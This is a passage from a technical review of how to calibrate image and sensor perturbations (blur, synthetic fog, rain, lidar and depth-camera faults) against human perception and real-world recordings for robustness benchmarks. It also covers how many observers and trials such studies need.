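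Rank correlation can also be high for a metric that matches perturbations badly. Suppose observers rate blur and noise identically at each of five levels, from 1 to 5. A metric gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the blur but 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the noise. A designer who uses this metric to match blur to noise will be off by one level every time, yet the rank correlation between the metric and the ratings is 0.95.

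### Trained models as observers

Another option is to train a model directly on observers' answers. In 2020, Dolhasz and colleagues used the thresholds they had measured for brightening and darkening objects to train a network that detects exposure changes people would notice. Such a network can learn effects of image content that a general formula misses, such as a change being easier to see on one object than on another. But its predictions also reflect the conditions of the experiment, in which observers knew where to look. And because it is trained only on exposure thresholds, it has no basis for judging blur or fog.

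General vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words, need no such training, and a tester can ask them to rate a picture. DistortBench tests some of the skills that rating requires. The model receives only the degraded photograph and chooses among four answers, each naming a distortion and a level, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, answered 61.9% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Three people with imaging experience averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote reached 65.7%, with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 71.5%.

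The best model performs about as well as one experienced person on this task, which is not enough to make it a good stand-in for a panel. DistortBench counts an answer as correct if it matches the software setting, whatever the picture looks like. A substitute for observers has to answer as they would, including their mistakes, so testers should compare the two picture by picture. The models also vary a lot in where they fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% at level 1 and 72.9% at level 5, so it would be least dependable for faint perturbations, where designers most need to know what people can see. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered the score in four of five comparisons.

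In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgements of whether image changes are visible with a model's. They studied *unrestricted adversarial examples*, pictures that an attacker alters to fool a classifier without keeping the pixel changes small. Some attacks recolour parts of a photograph where many colours look natural, such as a wall, and others use an image generator to rework the picture. The attacker wants the changes to go unnoticed, and pixel distance cannot measure whether people notice them. Fazlija and colleagues found that many earlier papers on such attacks either did not check this or used only automated metrics.

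The study ran online and took each participant about 18 minutes. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and a test of whether they understood the task. They then rated how modified each picture looked, and checks during the session identified people who were not paying attention. The 346 participants gave more than 34,000 ratings of pictures drawn from 3,000 real photographs and 7,000 altered ones.

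Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if the average rating of its pictures is within a tolerance of the average for real photographs:

|average rating of altered pictures − average rating of real pictures| ≤ Δ

They use an equivalence test of the kind described in the previous section, with the tolerance Δ set at 0.2. If the altered pictures average 0.15 points higher than real photographs, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25, the attack has not passed because the true difference could exceed 0.2. Using real photographs as the baseline also accounts for people finding some unaltered pictures suspicious. One weakness is that the average can stay within the tolerance while a few pictures look obviously fake.

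None of the six attacks passed. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of them. For the other two, a tester who relied on the model alone could have mistaken visible changes for invisible ones. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only for preliminary screening, which seems right. A designer can revise an attack that the model detects without paying for a human panel, but people still have to check any attack it doesn't detect. Newer models may do better, but a tester needs to repeat the comparison for each one, because a better general model is not necessarily closer to human perception.

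### Testing a metric on perturbations it has not seen

Before using a metric or model in place of observers, a tester can check how well it predicts human answers for perturbations left out of the calibration. For example, a tester could predict the accuracy limit for each of the eight perturbations in the car experiment by averaging the limits for the other seven. This would predict 0.82 for frost, close to the measured limit of 0.84, but 0.88 for colour jitter, where the measured limit was only 0.48. A tester who relied on the colour jitter prediction would include pictures far beyond the point where people start to make mistakes, and would count the machine's failures on them against it.

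A fuller version of this check has six steps:

1. Decide which human answer the metric has to predict, such as a recognition threshold or a rating of strength, and how large an error is acceptable. Half a severity level might be a reasonable limit for a benchmark with five levels.
2. Collect human answers for several families of perturbation, such as blur, noise, weather and colour. Include direct matches between families, such as blur against noise. Without these, the check covers only the order of levels within each perturbation, which is the easy part.
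3. Leave out one whole family, fit the relation between metric and human answers on the others, and predict the answers for the missing family. Leaving out only Gaussian noise would be too easy, because shot noise and uniform noise look so similar to it. Repeat this until every family has had its turn.
4. Hold back some photographs as well, including some with much more or much less texture than the rest.
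5. Express the errors in severity levels or in units of the severity parameter, and report the largest error along with the average. Check also whether the metric predicts better than the programmed level does on its own. If not, it adds nothing.
6. Use the metric only for families where it stayed within the limit, and measure the others with people.

If the metric fails only for colour changes, for example, the tester can still use it for blur and noise and have the panel judge only colour changes. A new kind of perturbation, such as missing patches in a depth image, belongs to none of the tested families, so the tester needs human judgements of it before relying on the metric's score.

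## Checking the realism of weather effects and sensor faults

A designer can set synthetic fog to the right perceived strength and still produce something that no camera would record. Realism therefore needs a separate check, and it can mean three things: the picture looks real to people, the computation follows the physics of the real effect, or the perturbation causes the same failures in an AI system as the real condition does. A perturbation can meet one of these standards and miss the others. For example, an unfocused lens, a moving camera and the camera's smoothing software can all produce similar-looking blur, but Becker and colleagues point out that a detector that works on one kind may fail on another. Researchers have checked synthetic fog against all three standards, so it is a good example of how the results can differ between them.

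### The physics of fog in a photograph

Most fog simulators for photographs use the same formula. Fog weakens the light that comes from an object, and its droplets also scatter light from the surroundings into the camera. This added light is the *airlight*. For each pixel,

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where J is the brightness in the clear picture, d the distance to the object, A the brightness of the airlight and β the density of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, so it equals ln 20 ÷ β, or about 3 ÷ β.

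Suppose the visibility is 150 metres, so that β is 0.02 per metre. A dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the wall behind it 0.5 and the airlight 0.8. At 30 metres, t is 0.55, which gives the car a brightness of 0.47 and the wall 0.64. At 150 metres, t is 0.05, and the two values are 0.770 and 0.785. The difference in brightness between the car and the wall shrinks from 0.30 in clear air to 0.16 at 30 metres and 0.015 at 150 metres.

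The formula needs a distance for every pixel, so wrong distances can spoil the picture even if the formula is right. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tried a program that fills the gaps between measured distances, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. At that distance, with a visibility of 150 metres, about 41% of the clear sky would show through the fog. Their fog simulator, Clear2Fog, instead uses a program that estimates distance from the photograph alone. Its typical error within 120 metres was larger, at 3.9 metres compared with 1.9 for the gap-filling program, but it places the sky kilometres away, where fog hides it completely.

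Simulators that sample the airlight's colour from a clear sky produce bluish fog, whereas real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections and found that the airlight was almost neutral grey. Clear2Fog therefore uses grey airlight with a brightness between 0.637 and 0.856. Those limits are the average brightnesses of the two collections, so some of the real fog must lie outside them.

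Even with perfect distances and colours, the standard fog formula is incomplete. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) object that it uses a single airlight, which cannot represent street lamps and headlights shining into fog at night, and that it ignores light reflected into the fog by the scene. They also object that it models only the light reaching the camera, whereas real foggy photographs, once their contrast is enhanced, show more noise as the fog thickens. Their *SynFog* instead simulates the paths of light through the fog, followed by the effects of the lens, the sensor and the camera's processing. These objections are relevant to *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which applies the standard formula to a large set of simulated driving scenes, half of them at night.

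To test their simulation, Xie and colleagues built a glass chamber 1.5 metres long, with lights at the front, a mist generator and two fans to spread the fog evenly. A laser measured the density:

β = ln(P₀ ÷ P) ÷ u

where P₀ is the laser's power without fog and P its power after u metres of fog. They filled the chamber until a colour chart inside disappeared, then photographed the chart every second as the fog cleared. A virtual copy of the chamber, with the same lights, chart and camera, produced a simulated picture for each measured density, so they could compare the colours in real and simulated pictures directly.

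The chamber's fog has to be much denser than fog on a road. If the laser loses half its power over 1.5 metres, the visibility is about 6.5 metres. In road fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the laser would lose only 3% of its power over the same path. Transmission depends only on density times distance, so dense fog over a short path is a fair substitute in that respect. But droplets from a mist generator may differ in size from natural ones, and a colour chart in a dark box can't reveal mistakes in the distances across a street scene.

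### Asking which fog looks more real

Mohamed and Huang also asked people to judge how realistic Clear2Fog's images were. They used Clear2Fog to add fog to 20 photographs chosen at random from KITTI, a collection of street recordings made from a car, and compared the results with the same photographs in Multifog KITTI, an older foggy version of the collection. For each photograph, they set Clear2Fog to the visibility that Multifog KITTI had used, between 20 and 80 metres, so that participants would not simply be choosing a fog density. Twenty-two non-experts saw the clear photograph and the two foggy versions side by side, without knowing which program had made which, and chose the more realistic fog.

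Participants preferred Clear2Fog in 409 of the 440 judgements (92.95%). Mohamed and Huang also report an agreement score of 0.75 between participants, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score would be about 0.74 if every photograph had the same 93% chance of a vote for Clear2Fog, so it adds little to the preference rate. It does suggest that the 31 dissenting votes were spread over many photographs, because the score would have been higher if they had been concentrated on a few.

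Participants clearly preferred Clear2Fog to Multifog KITTI, but the study included no real fog, so they could not have reported that both versions looked fake. They may have picked Clear2Fog because the other version had a clear sky or a colour cast, the faults Clear2Fog was designed to remove. A third simulator might beat Clear2Fog by just as much. The result supports replacing Multifog KITTI with Clear2Fog where appearance matters, but it cannot show how close Clear2Fog comes to real fog.

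### Mixing real and synthetic pictures

The real-or-synthetic choice from the first section is a stronger test because it includes real photographs. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) set the precedent by testing whether people could tell computer-generated pictures, mostly of faces, from real ones. Half the pictures in each test were real, and the observers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, knew this proportion. To qualify, they had to classify correctly at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the generated ones in a practice set of 100. They then earned two cents for each correct answer.

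In the timed version, a picture first appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by four brief noise masks. A staircase procedure then adjusted the exposure between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The score is the exposure at which observers answer correctly about 75% of the time, so a higher score means more convincing pictures. StyleGAN, the best of four face generators, scored 439 milliseconds on small faces. The two worst scored about 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure available, so the timed test could not distinguish between them.

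In the simpler, untimed version, each of 30 observers sees 50 real and 50 generated pictures, and the score is the share of wrong answers. It took 10 minutes per observer instead of an hour, and it separated the two worst generators from each other, at 10.0% and 3.8%. StyleGAN scored 50.7%, so observers did no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues interpret an error rate above 50% as generated pictures looking more real than real ones. That interpretation needs care, because observers may be inclined to answer "real" whatever they see. They mistook 62.2% of StyleGAN's generated faces for real, but they also accepted only 60.7% of the real faces, so they had this inclination and could not tell the two kinds apart. Resolution also matters. Those faces were only 64 pixels wide, and the error rate was 27.6% for 1,024-pixel faces from another version of StyleGAN. A tester who shrinks synthetic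 foggy street scenes to fit a web page may therefore hide flaws that observers would otherwise notice.

Real and synthetic fog pictures should match in camera, type of road, season and range of visibility, so that observers cannot tell them apart by traffic or leaves on the trees. The clear photographs to which fog is added should also have overcast light, because the fog formula only fades hard shadows, while real fog usually softens them. Xie and colleagues use only cloudy skies in their simulated scenes to make the lighting realistic.

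An untimed test is safer for fog, because observers who see an image only briefly may miss a small hole in the fog around a tree. The tester would then conclude only that the flaw is hard to see at a glance. A timed test is more useful for ranking simulators whose flaws everyone can find eventually.

### Fog that causes the same failures

Mohamed and Huang compared their participants' preference with the simulated fog's effect on object detectors. They trained detectors first on foggy versions of KITTI and then on real foggy photographs, and tested them on other real foggy photographs. This time, both fog simulators used the same distances and differed only in the airlight. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the second figure in each row is the standard deviation between training runs.

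| Synthetic fog in the first stage | Score on real fog |
|---|---|
| None | 0.255 ± 0.002 |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 0.259 ± 0.011 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 0.272 ± 0.014 |
| Multifog KITTI's airlight | 0.279 ± 0.011 |

Training on the fog that people preferred gave the detectors no detectable advantage. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge colour and the consistency of the whole scene, while detectors rely on the features that identify objects, which a blue tint barely affects. However, participants compared the complete simulators, including their different distances, so the detectors were not trained on the same pairs of pictures that people judged. With so few training runs, the overlapping results also don't establish that the two kinds of fog are equally useful.

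In another test, detectors were trained on a much larger driving dataset without any real fog. The one trained on clear weather scored 0.065 on real fog, slightly ahead of those trained with Clear2Fog at one density (0.063) and at mixed densities (0.059). All three scores are so low that the change of camera and location probably did more harm than the fog. The result is a reason not to assume that synthetic fog will prepare a detector for real fog, but it gives little evidence about which details of the synthetic fog are wrong.

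Robustness testers, unlike people who train detectors, need to know whether a system that does badly in synthetic fog will also do badly in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or person. They scored each network on photographs altered with the ImageNet-C perturbations at level 3 and on ACDC, a collection of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Then they calculated how strongly the two sets of scores correlated.

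| Synthetic perturbation | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a human observer, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, but it predicts the networks' scores well. Synthetic fog predicts only about 12% of the variation in networks' scores in real fog (0.349 squared), much less than synthetic frost does. This result applies to ImageNet-C's fog, which does not depend on distance, and may not hold for fog made with the formula above. The weak match between brightness and night is expected because ImageNet-C's brightness perturbation lightens pictures.

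These correlations may partly reflect overall network quality. A better network tends to score higher on everything, including frost and fog, which could explain why frost scores predict fog scores at all. Comparing how far each network's score drops from its clean score would reduce this problem. As with image-quality metrics, a high correlation also doesn't rule out a mismatch in strength. For example, synthetic fog could lower every network's score by 5 points and real fog by 30.

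A detector can also get the same score in real and synthetic fog while making different mistakes. If it misses 30 of 100 road signs in real fog and 30 of the same 100 in synthetic fog, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 9 signs. An overlap of only 9 would therefore mean that the synthetic test has not identified the signs at risk. ACDC pairs its bad-weather photographs with clear ones of the same places, so a tester could add synthetic fog to the clear photographs and make this comparison for signs and other fixed objects.

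### Sensors whose signals people do not see

Depth cameras, lidar and radar measure distance. A depth camera produces an image with a distance at each pixel. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, which gives a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Observers see only pictures made from these signals, and the choice of colours affects what they notice.

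If a grey scale with 256 steps covers 10 metres of depth, each step is about 4 centimetres, and a smaller error may not appear. A rainbow scale can show the same error as a stripe where two colours meet.

Clear2Fog and FogDrive both simulate fog in lidar data with the method from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021). For each point, the program calculates two echoes, one from the object and one from the fog. It multiplies the object's echo by e^(−2αR), where R is the distance and α the density of the fog, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point closer to the sensor, which creates a false object. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and lowers its intensity.

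In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, an object 30 metres away keeps only 2.7% of its echo. Panwar and colleagues colour their lidar pictures by height, so a point that has lost 97% of its intensity looks the same as before, as long as it is still there. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of many lidar models, shows intensity instead, so the same loss would be obvious in its pictures. Two panels could therefore disagree about the same simulated fog just because their pictures were coloured differently.

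Viewpoint matters in the same way. False points from fog tend to form a half circle near the sensor, which stands out from above but may be hard to see from the driver's position. The lidar fog method's developers compared their result by eye with a recording from real fog and found a similar half circle, which an older simulator lacked. They chose a clear-weather scene with a layout similar to the real one, which makes the comparison easier, but it is still only one example. It is reasonable evidence that the method produces the right kind of pattern, but not that it produces the right number of false points.

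Observers may accept a radar perturbation that is physically unrealistic. Panwar and colleagues add no fog to their radar data because the radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected. A panel might well find a radar picture with added fog noise plausible, since most people expect fog to interfere with sensors. Rain does affect radar, because raindrops are large enough to scatter and weaken the signals.

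### Four faults of depth cameras

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces four depth perturbations for testing robots that navigate indoors. Its simulator normally supplies perfect distances, which no real depth camera does.

*Gaussian noise* adds a random error to each reading, to imitate the jitter caused by cheap sensors, long distances and changing indoor light. Jiang and colleagues cite measurements of the noise in a particular depth camera. Realistic noise has to match both the average size of the jitter and how it changes with distance. If a camera's readings vary by 0.5 centimetres at one metre and by 5 centimetres at four metres, adding 2 centimetres everywhere makes near objects too noisy and far ones too clean. The strength of the noise matters a great deal, since this fault cut the success rate of two navigation programs from 50% to 2% and 0%.

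*Missing data* removes readings, as happens when a sensor's light passes through glass or bounces away from a shiny surface. The missing or wrongly large values should therefore lie where the glass and mirrors are. Randomly scattered holes could remove the same number of pixels but leave every glass door fully visible to the robot. The works that Jiang and colleagues cite for this fault are about filling gaps in depth images, so they are weaker evidence for the pattern of the gaps than measured failures would be.

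*Multipath* affects time-of-flight cameras, which calculate distance from the travel time of light. Near a corner, some light hits two walls before it returns. If the direct round trip is 4 metres and the detour is 5 metres, the two signals correspond to distances of 2 and 2.5 metres. A sensor that averaged these distances, giving the detour a weight of one fifth, would report 2.1 metres. Real sensors combine the signals in more complicated ways, but the error still depends on the shape of the room and how reflective its walls are. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies that model or correct such errors in real cameras.

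*Quantization* rounds the distances to fewer possible values, as a device may do to save memory or bandwidth. This fault is the easiest to reproduce faithfully because the simulation performs the same operation as the device, so only the size of the rounding step needs checking.

Jiang and colleagues set each fault's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, normally at 0.5 or 0.6, and say this causes significant but realistic damage. Their references support the existence of such faults. But their paper does not compare the perturbed depth images with recordings from a real camera, so it is unclear whether 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary sensor or a broken one.

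A tester could check much of this with a few recordings. Several hundred frames of a still, flat wall at different distances show how jitter grows with distance. The tester can also record a glass door and an empty corner, and compare the readings with distances from a tape measure or an accurate laser scanner to see where readings disappear and how far multipath shifts them. The tester can then fit the perturbation to one set of recordings and check it on another.

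The same approach works for noise in colour images. For low light, Jiang and colleagues use a sensor noise model with separate parts for the random arrival of light, errors in the electronics, stripes that affect whole rows, and rounding. Checking only the average noise level can miss errors in such a model. For example, two simulations may have the same average noise even though only one has stripes, which a network might mistake for edges.

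### Testing simulated weather against lidar recordings

In *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023) tested a lidar simulation against recordings from a real sensor of the same model. They recorded artificial rain in a large facility in Japan and artificial fog in one in Germany. The main target was a dark plate that reflects 3% of the light. It was 20 metres away for the signal measurements in rain and 15.3 metres away in fog. The rain ranged from 16 to 98 millimetres an hour.

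They compared the raw signal first, by its loss of strength and its ratio to the noise. Then they compared the points that the sensor reports. The *detection rate* is the number of points from the target in bad weather divided by the number in dry air. The *false detection rate* divides the number of points from the rain or fog in front of the target by the same dry number. For each measure, they calculated the average percentage error:

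error = average of |measured − simulated| ÷ measured

| Measure | Error in rain | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal strength | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Detection rate | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| False detection rate | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The simulation predicted well how much of the target the sensor would still detect. Its predictions of false detections in fog were off by almost half on average, and the error grew as the fog thickened. A tester could rely on it to predict when a car would stop detecting a dark object, but not how often the car would brake because of a false detection in fog. The absolute rates also matter, because percentage errors look large when the measured values are small. For example, a simulated rate of 3% against a measured 2% counts as a 50% error.

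Haider and colleagues give several reasons for the mismatch in fog. They had neither measured nor modelled the droplet sizes of the real fog, droplets change size as fog ages, and the facility could not hold the visibility constant. The rain results support the explanation about drop size. The signal errors in the table come from a simulation that used the mix of drop sizes measured in the Japanese facility. With a standard formula for natural rain instead, the error in signal loss rose from 16.2% to 31.6%, and the error in the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 4.3% to 9.1%.

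This also means that the simulation matched the facility's rain, which may differ from rain outdoors. In an extreme example from *LIBRE*, most of the lidars in a weather chamber detected the water from the sprinklers as vertical pillars. A simulation that reproduced this recording perfectly would also reproduce the pillars.

The rainfall stated by a test facility can be wrong. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report calibration measurements from the outdoor rain system at CARISSMA, the German centre where Haider and colleagues made their fog recordings. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. They also describe an experiment at another facility in which a lidar lost points from its target as the rain increased, then regained some at the highest setting, 120 millimetres an hour. The researchers who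 ran that experiment attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their spread.

Xia and colleagues compare artificial rain with real rain in two ways. The direct check compares the sizes and falling speeds of the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain. The indirect check compares the number of lidar points on a target and their average reflectivity with 728 recordings made in real rain. They measured the artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Even their two preferred paths differed, with one equivalent to 11.5 millimetres of real rain an hour and the other to 8.3, so a single rainfall figure for a facility may not show a difference of that size.

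Another indirect check is to train detectors on the simulated data. In *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), researchers retrained three detectors with rain from their own lidar simulator and from two others, then tested them on real rainy scenes. Their simulator gave the best results in most cases, which they took as validation of its physics. However, one of the other simulators was a fog model they had adapted to rain, which made the comparison less demanding. As with Clear2Fog, data can also be useful for training even if the simulated errors are inaccurate. For example, a simulator that produces too many false points might improve a detector's score by making it more cautious.

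Recordings in natural weather avoid the peculiarities of sprinklers and fog machines, but the weather must be measured at the same time. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left a lidar in one place for a long period and recorded fog, rain, snow and direct sunlight with synchronised weather readings. With such data, a tester can find how many false points the real sensor produced at a given rain rate, run the simulation at the same rate and compare the two distributions. Comparing averages is not enough, because ten false points in every scan and a burst of a thousand in one scan out of a hundred have the same average, but a vehicle may ignore the steady ten and brake for the burst.

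## How many observers and images a calibration needs

The human checks described so far used between three and 7,718 people. Either size can be reasonable, depending on the claim. A few observers may be enough to show how perceived strength grows with noise, but a claim about what nearly everyone can recognise takes dozens. The number of photographs also matters.

### Why extra trials cannot replace people

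Suppose N observers each complete T trials, and the experimenter averages their thresholds. If the observers are a random sample of the people the claim is about, the variance of that average is

σ²(between) ÷ N + σ²(within) ÷ (N × T)

where σ(between) is the standard deviation of people's true thresholds and σ(within) is the random variation that a single trial contributes. Extra trials shrink only the part that contains T. The differences between people remain, however carefully the experimenter measures each person.

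In the blur example, observers chose among 16 words and reached 75% correct at 4.9 pixels. If this is the average threshold and people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±1.2 pixels with five observers and ±0.5 with twenty, even with unlimited trials per observer. These intervals use multipliers of 2.78 and 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because the experimenter also has to estimate the standard deviation from the panel.

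With a realistic number of trials, the intervals are slightly wider. In the same example, 200 answers gave one threshold with a margin of about 0.6 pixels, which implies a σ(within) of about 4.3 pixels.

| Observers | Trials each | Total trials | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | ±1.30 pixels |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | ±1.25 pixels |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±0.55 pixels |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | ±0.49 pixels |

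Collecting ten times as many trials from the same five people hardly reduces the margin, but spreading the original 1,000 trials over twenty people more than halves it.

Extra trials are more useful when individual measurements are noisy and people are alike. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, reanalysed eight data sets from psychology and neuroscience, and in all of them measurements varied more within a person than between people. In one data set, 38 observers detected faint striped patterns with one eye or both. The measured advantage of using both eyes had a standard deviation of 3.6 decibels across observers, but Baker and colleagues estimate that real differences between people had a standard deviation of only 1.3 decibels. The rest of the variation was measurement noise, which more trials can reduce.

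They also worked out which designs would have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. About six observers were enough if each completed all the trials, roughly 225 per condition. With twelve observers, each needed to complete only 30% of the trials, and with 38, only 15%. The twelve-observer design needed the fewest trials in total, about 800 per condition, compared with roughly 1,300 for the other two.

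These figures are for the difference between two conditions in the same person. Someone with sharp eyes does well in both, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation between people. A tester who asks whether blur hides objects more than noise does can make the same kind of comparison and may need only a small panel, but this method doesn't work for finding an absolute limit in pixels.

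### A limit for the average person fails half the panel

Suppose the tester limits the blur to 4.9 pixels, the mean threshold, because people can still recognise the objects at that level. If thresholds are spread symmetrically around the mean, about half the population has a lower threshold and scores below 75% on those pictures. A larger panel would estimate the mean more precisely, but about half the population would still fall below it.

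If thresholds follow a normal curve, a limit that 90% of people can meet is 4.9 − 1.28 × 1, or 3.6 pixels. This calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known, but a tester who estimates them from a panel has to allow for errors in both. For 95% confidence that at least 90% of people can meet the limit, the multiplier has to rise from 1.28 to 1.93 with twenty observers and to 3.41 with five. The limit is then 3.0 pixels with twenty observers and 1.5 with five.

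Measurement noise also exaggerates the differences between people. In this example, thresholds measured with 50 trials per person have a standard deviation of about 1.17 pixels instead of 1. Baker and colleagues correct for this by subtracting σ²(within) ÷ T from the measured variance. Without the correction, a tester would set the 90% limit at 3.4 pixels instead of 3.6, even with a very large panel.

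Some checks collect only approval or objection, and it is tempting to read a unanimous panel as proof that nobody would object. If a share p of the population would object, the chance that N randomly chosen observers include no objector is (1 − p) to the power N. The largest share for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If none of 5 observers objects, up to about 45% of the population could still object. This bound falls to 19% with 14 observers and 5% with 60. For panels of more than about 20, dividing 3 by the number of observers gives nearly the same answer. The ITU standard, which is designed for average grades, requires at least 15 observers, which leaves a bound of 18%.

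To claim that at most 10% of people would object, a tester needs 29 observers if none object, or 46 if one does. For at most 5%, the numbers are 59 and 93. These numbers assume that the observers answer independently, and five colleagues who discuss the pictures as they go provide closer to one independent answer than five.

### What 122 answers out of 140 can support

When Oei and colleagues asked participants to pick the most reasonable of three corruption strengths, 122 of the 140 answers matched the strength in RobustSpring. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would be

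0.871 ± 1.96 × √(0.871 × 0.129 ÷ 140)

or about 82% to 93%. But the answers came from 14 sessions of ten choices each, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Someone who prefers mild damage will disagree with the benchmark again and again. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same person. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9. The 140 answers are then worth about 74 independent ones, and the margin rises from 5.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

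Agreement ranged from 70% to 100% across sessions, which limits how much clustering by observer can matter. Suppose each session had a different participant, and treat each participant's score as a single observation. The scores vary least if one person matched 7 times, one 10 times and everyone else 8 or 9 times, which gives an interval of about 83% to 91%. They vary most if six people matched 7 times and eight people 10 times, which gives 78% to 96%. Fourteen people who each had an 87% chance of agreeing on each picture would often produce a similar range by luck. Differences between observers are therefore unlikely to change the result much. With only 14 observers, however, up to 19% of the population could still be people who would score below 70% in such a session.

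Clustering by image could widen the margin more. Suppose all the participants judged the same ten images, with full agreement on seven and only 8 matching answers out of 14 on each of the other three, which also adds up to 122. If we treat the images as the sample, the margin is about 15 points and the interval runs from 72% to 100%. The average would then be a poor guide to agreement on a new image, because it would depend on how many difficult images happened to be in the set.

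To settle this, readers would need a table with one row per answer, listing the participant, frame, corruption type, chosen strength and position in the session. Most of these data should exist, since the web page recorded the strength each participant chose on each page. A statistical model that separately estimates variation between participants and between frames could then produce one interval that reflects both.

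### A few observers for hours, or thousands for a minute

Much of vision science relies on panels that would look far too small by these calculations. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend such studies, in which a few people each complete hundreds or thousands of trials. They treat every observer as a separate replication of the experiment. If four people all show the same relation between stimulus and response, the experimenter has found it four times and can see it without averaging their data.

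In their simulation, averaging across participants often hid an effect that only some of them had. Each of four artificial participants produced 400 response times in each of four conditions, which combined two factors. In some participants the two factors interacted, meaning that one changed the effect of the other, while in others their effects added up. Separate tests for each participant detected the interaction more than 90% of the time when it was present. A test on the group average did about as well when all four participants had the interaction, but detected it only about 30% of the time when the group included someone without it.

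This design suits calibration questions about the shape of a scale, such as whether perceived noise stops increasing at high strengths, or whether one scale can describe all of an observer's triplet answers. These questions are about individual observers, so the tester needs precise data from each one. If three observers' curves level off and a fourth keeps rising, the average curve would bend gently and fit none of them.

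Smith and Little accept that estimating a value for a population takes more participants. Two of the practices they praise also make small panels less suitable for setting limits. Vision scientists often use practised observers and scale the stimuli to each observer's own threshold. Both practices reduce the differences between people, which helps an experimenter study how vision works. But a robustness benchmark uses the same pictures for everyone, so its designers need to know about those differences.

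A small panel can still support a cautious statement about the population. Smith and Little consider an effect that appears in ten of twelve participants fairly replicable. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* points out that such a proportion describes the sample and does not by itself generalise to the population. For ten out of twelve, a standard 95% interval for the proportion of people who show the effect runs from 52% to 98%. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing each participant separately, with a known rate of false positives, and then estimating how common the effect is in the population, along with the uncertainty.

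*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* is more critical of small studies, warning that those with too little power usually miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they find. In the blur example, suppose two kinds of blur have thresholds half a pixel apart, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. With five observers, the average difference has to reach about 1.2 pixels to be significant, so the panel will usually miss the true difference. When it does find one, the estimate will be more than twice the true size. A tester who finds no significant difference among five people therefore can't conclude that the two kinds of blur are equally hard. The objection is weaker when hundreds of trials show a large effect clearly in every observer.

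The crowd study by Shen and colleagues is at the other extreme. Its 7,718 participants gave about 70,000 answers on perturbed pictures, an average of roughly nine each. The researchers recruited this many people so that unusual individuals would have little influence on the measure of average human performance, and the design is excellent for that purpose.

The sample has about 5,000 answers for each of the 14 perturbations, or an average of 125 for each of the 40 bands of visual change. At 70% correct, 125 independent answers have a margin of error of 8 percentage points. The fitted curve is more precise than this because it also uses answers from neighbouring bands, but the number of participants alone makes the estimate at any one strength look more precise than it is.

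Nine answers at different strengths are also too few to locate one person's threshold. A hierarchical model, which describes individuals and the population together, could combine thousands of these short records to estimate how much people differ. Smith and Little caution that such models pull individual estimates towards the average and can fail if their assumptions about the population are wrong.

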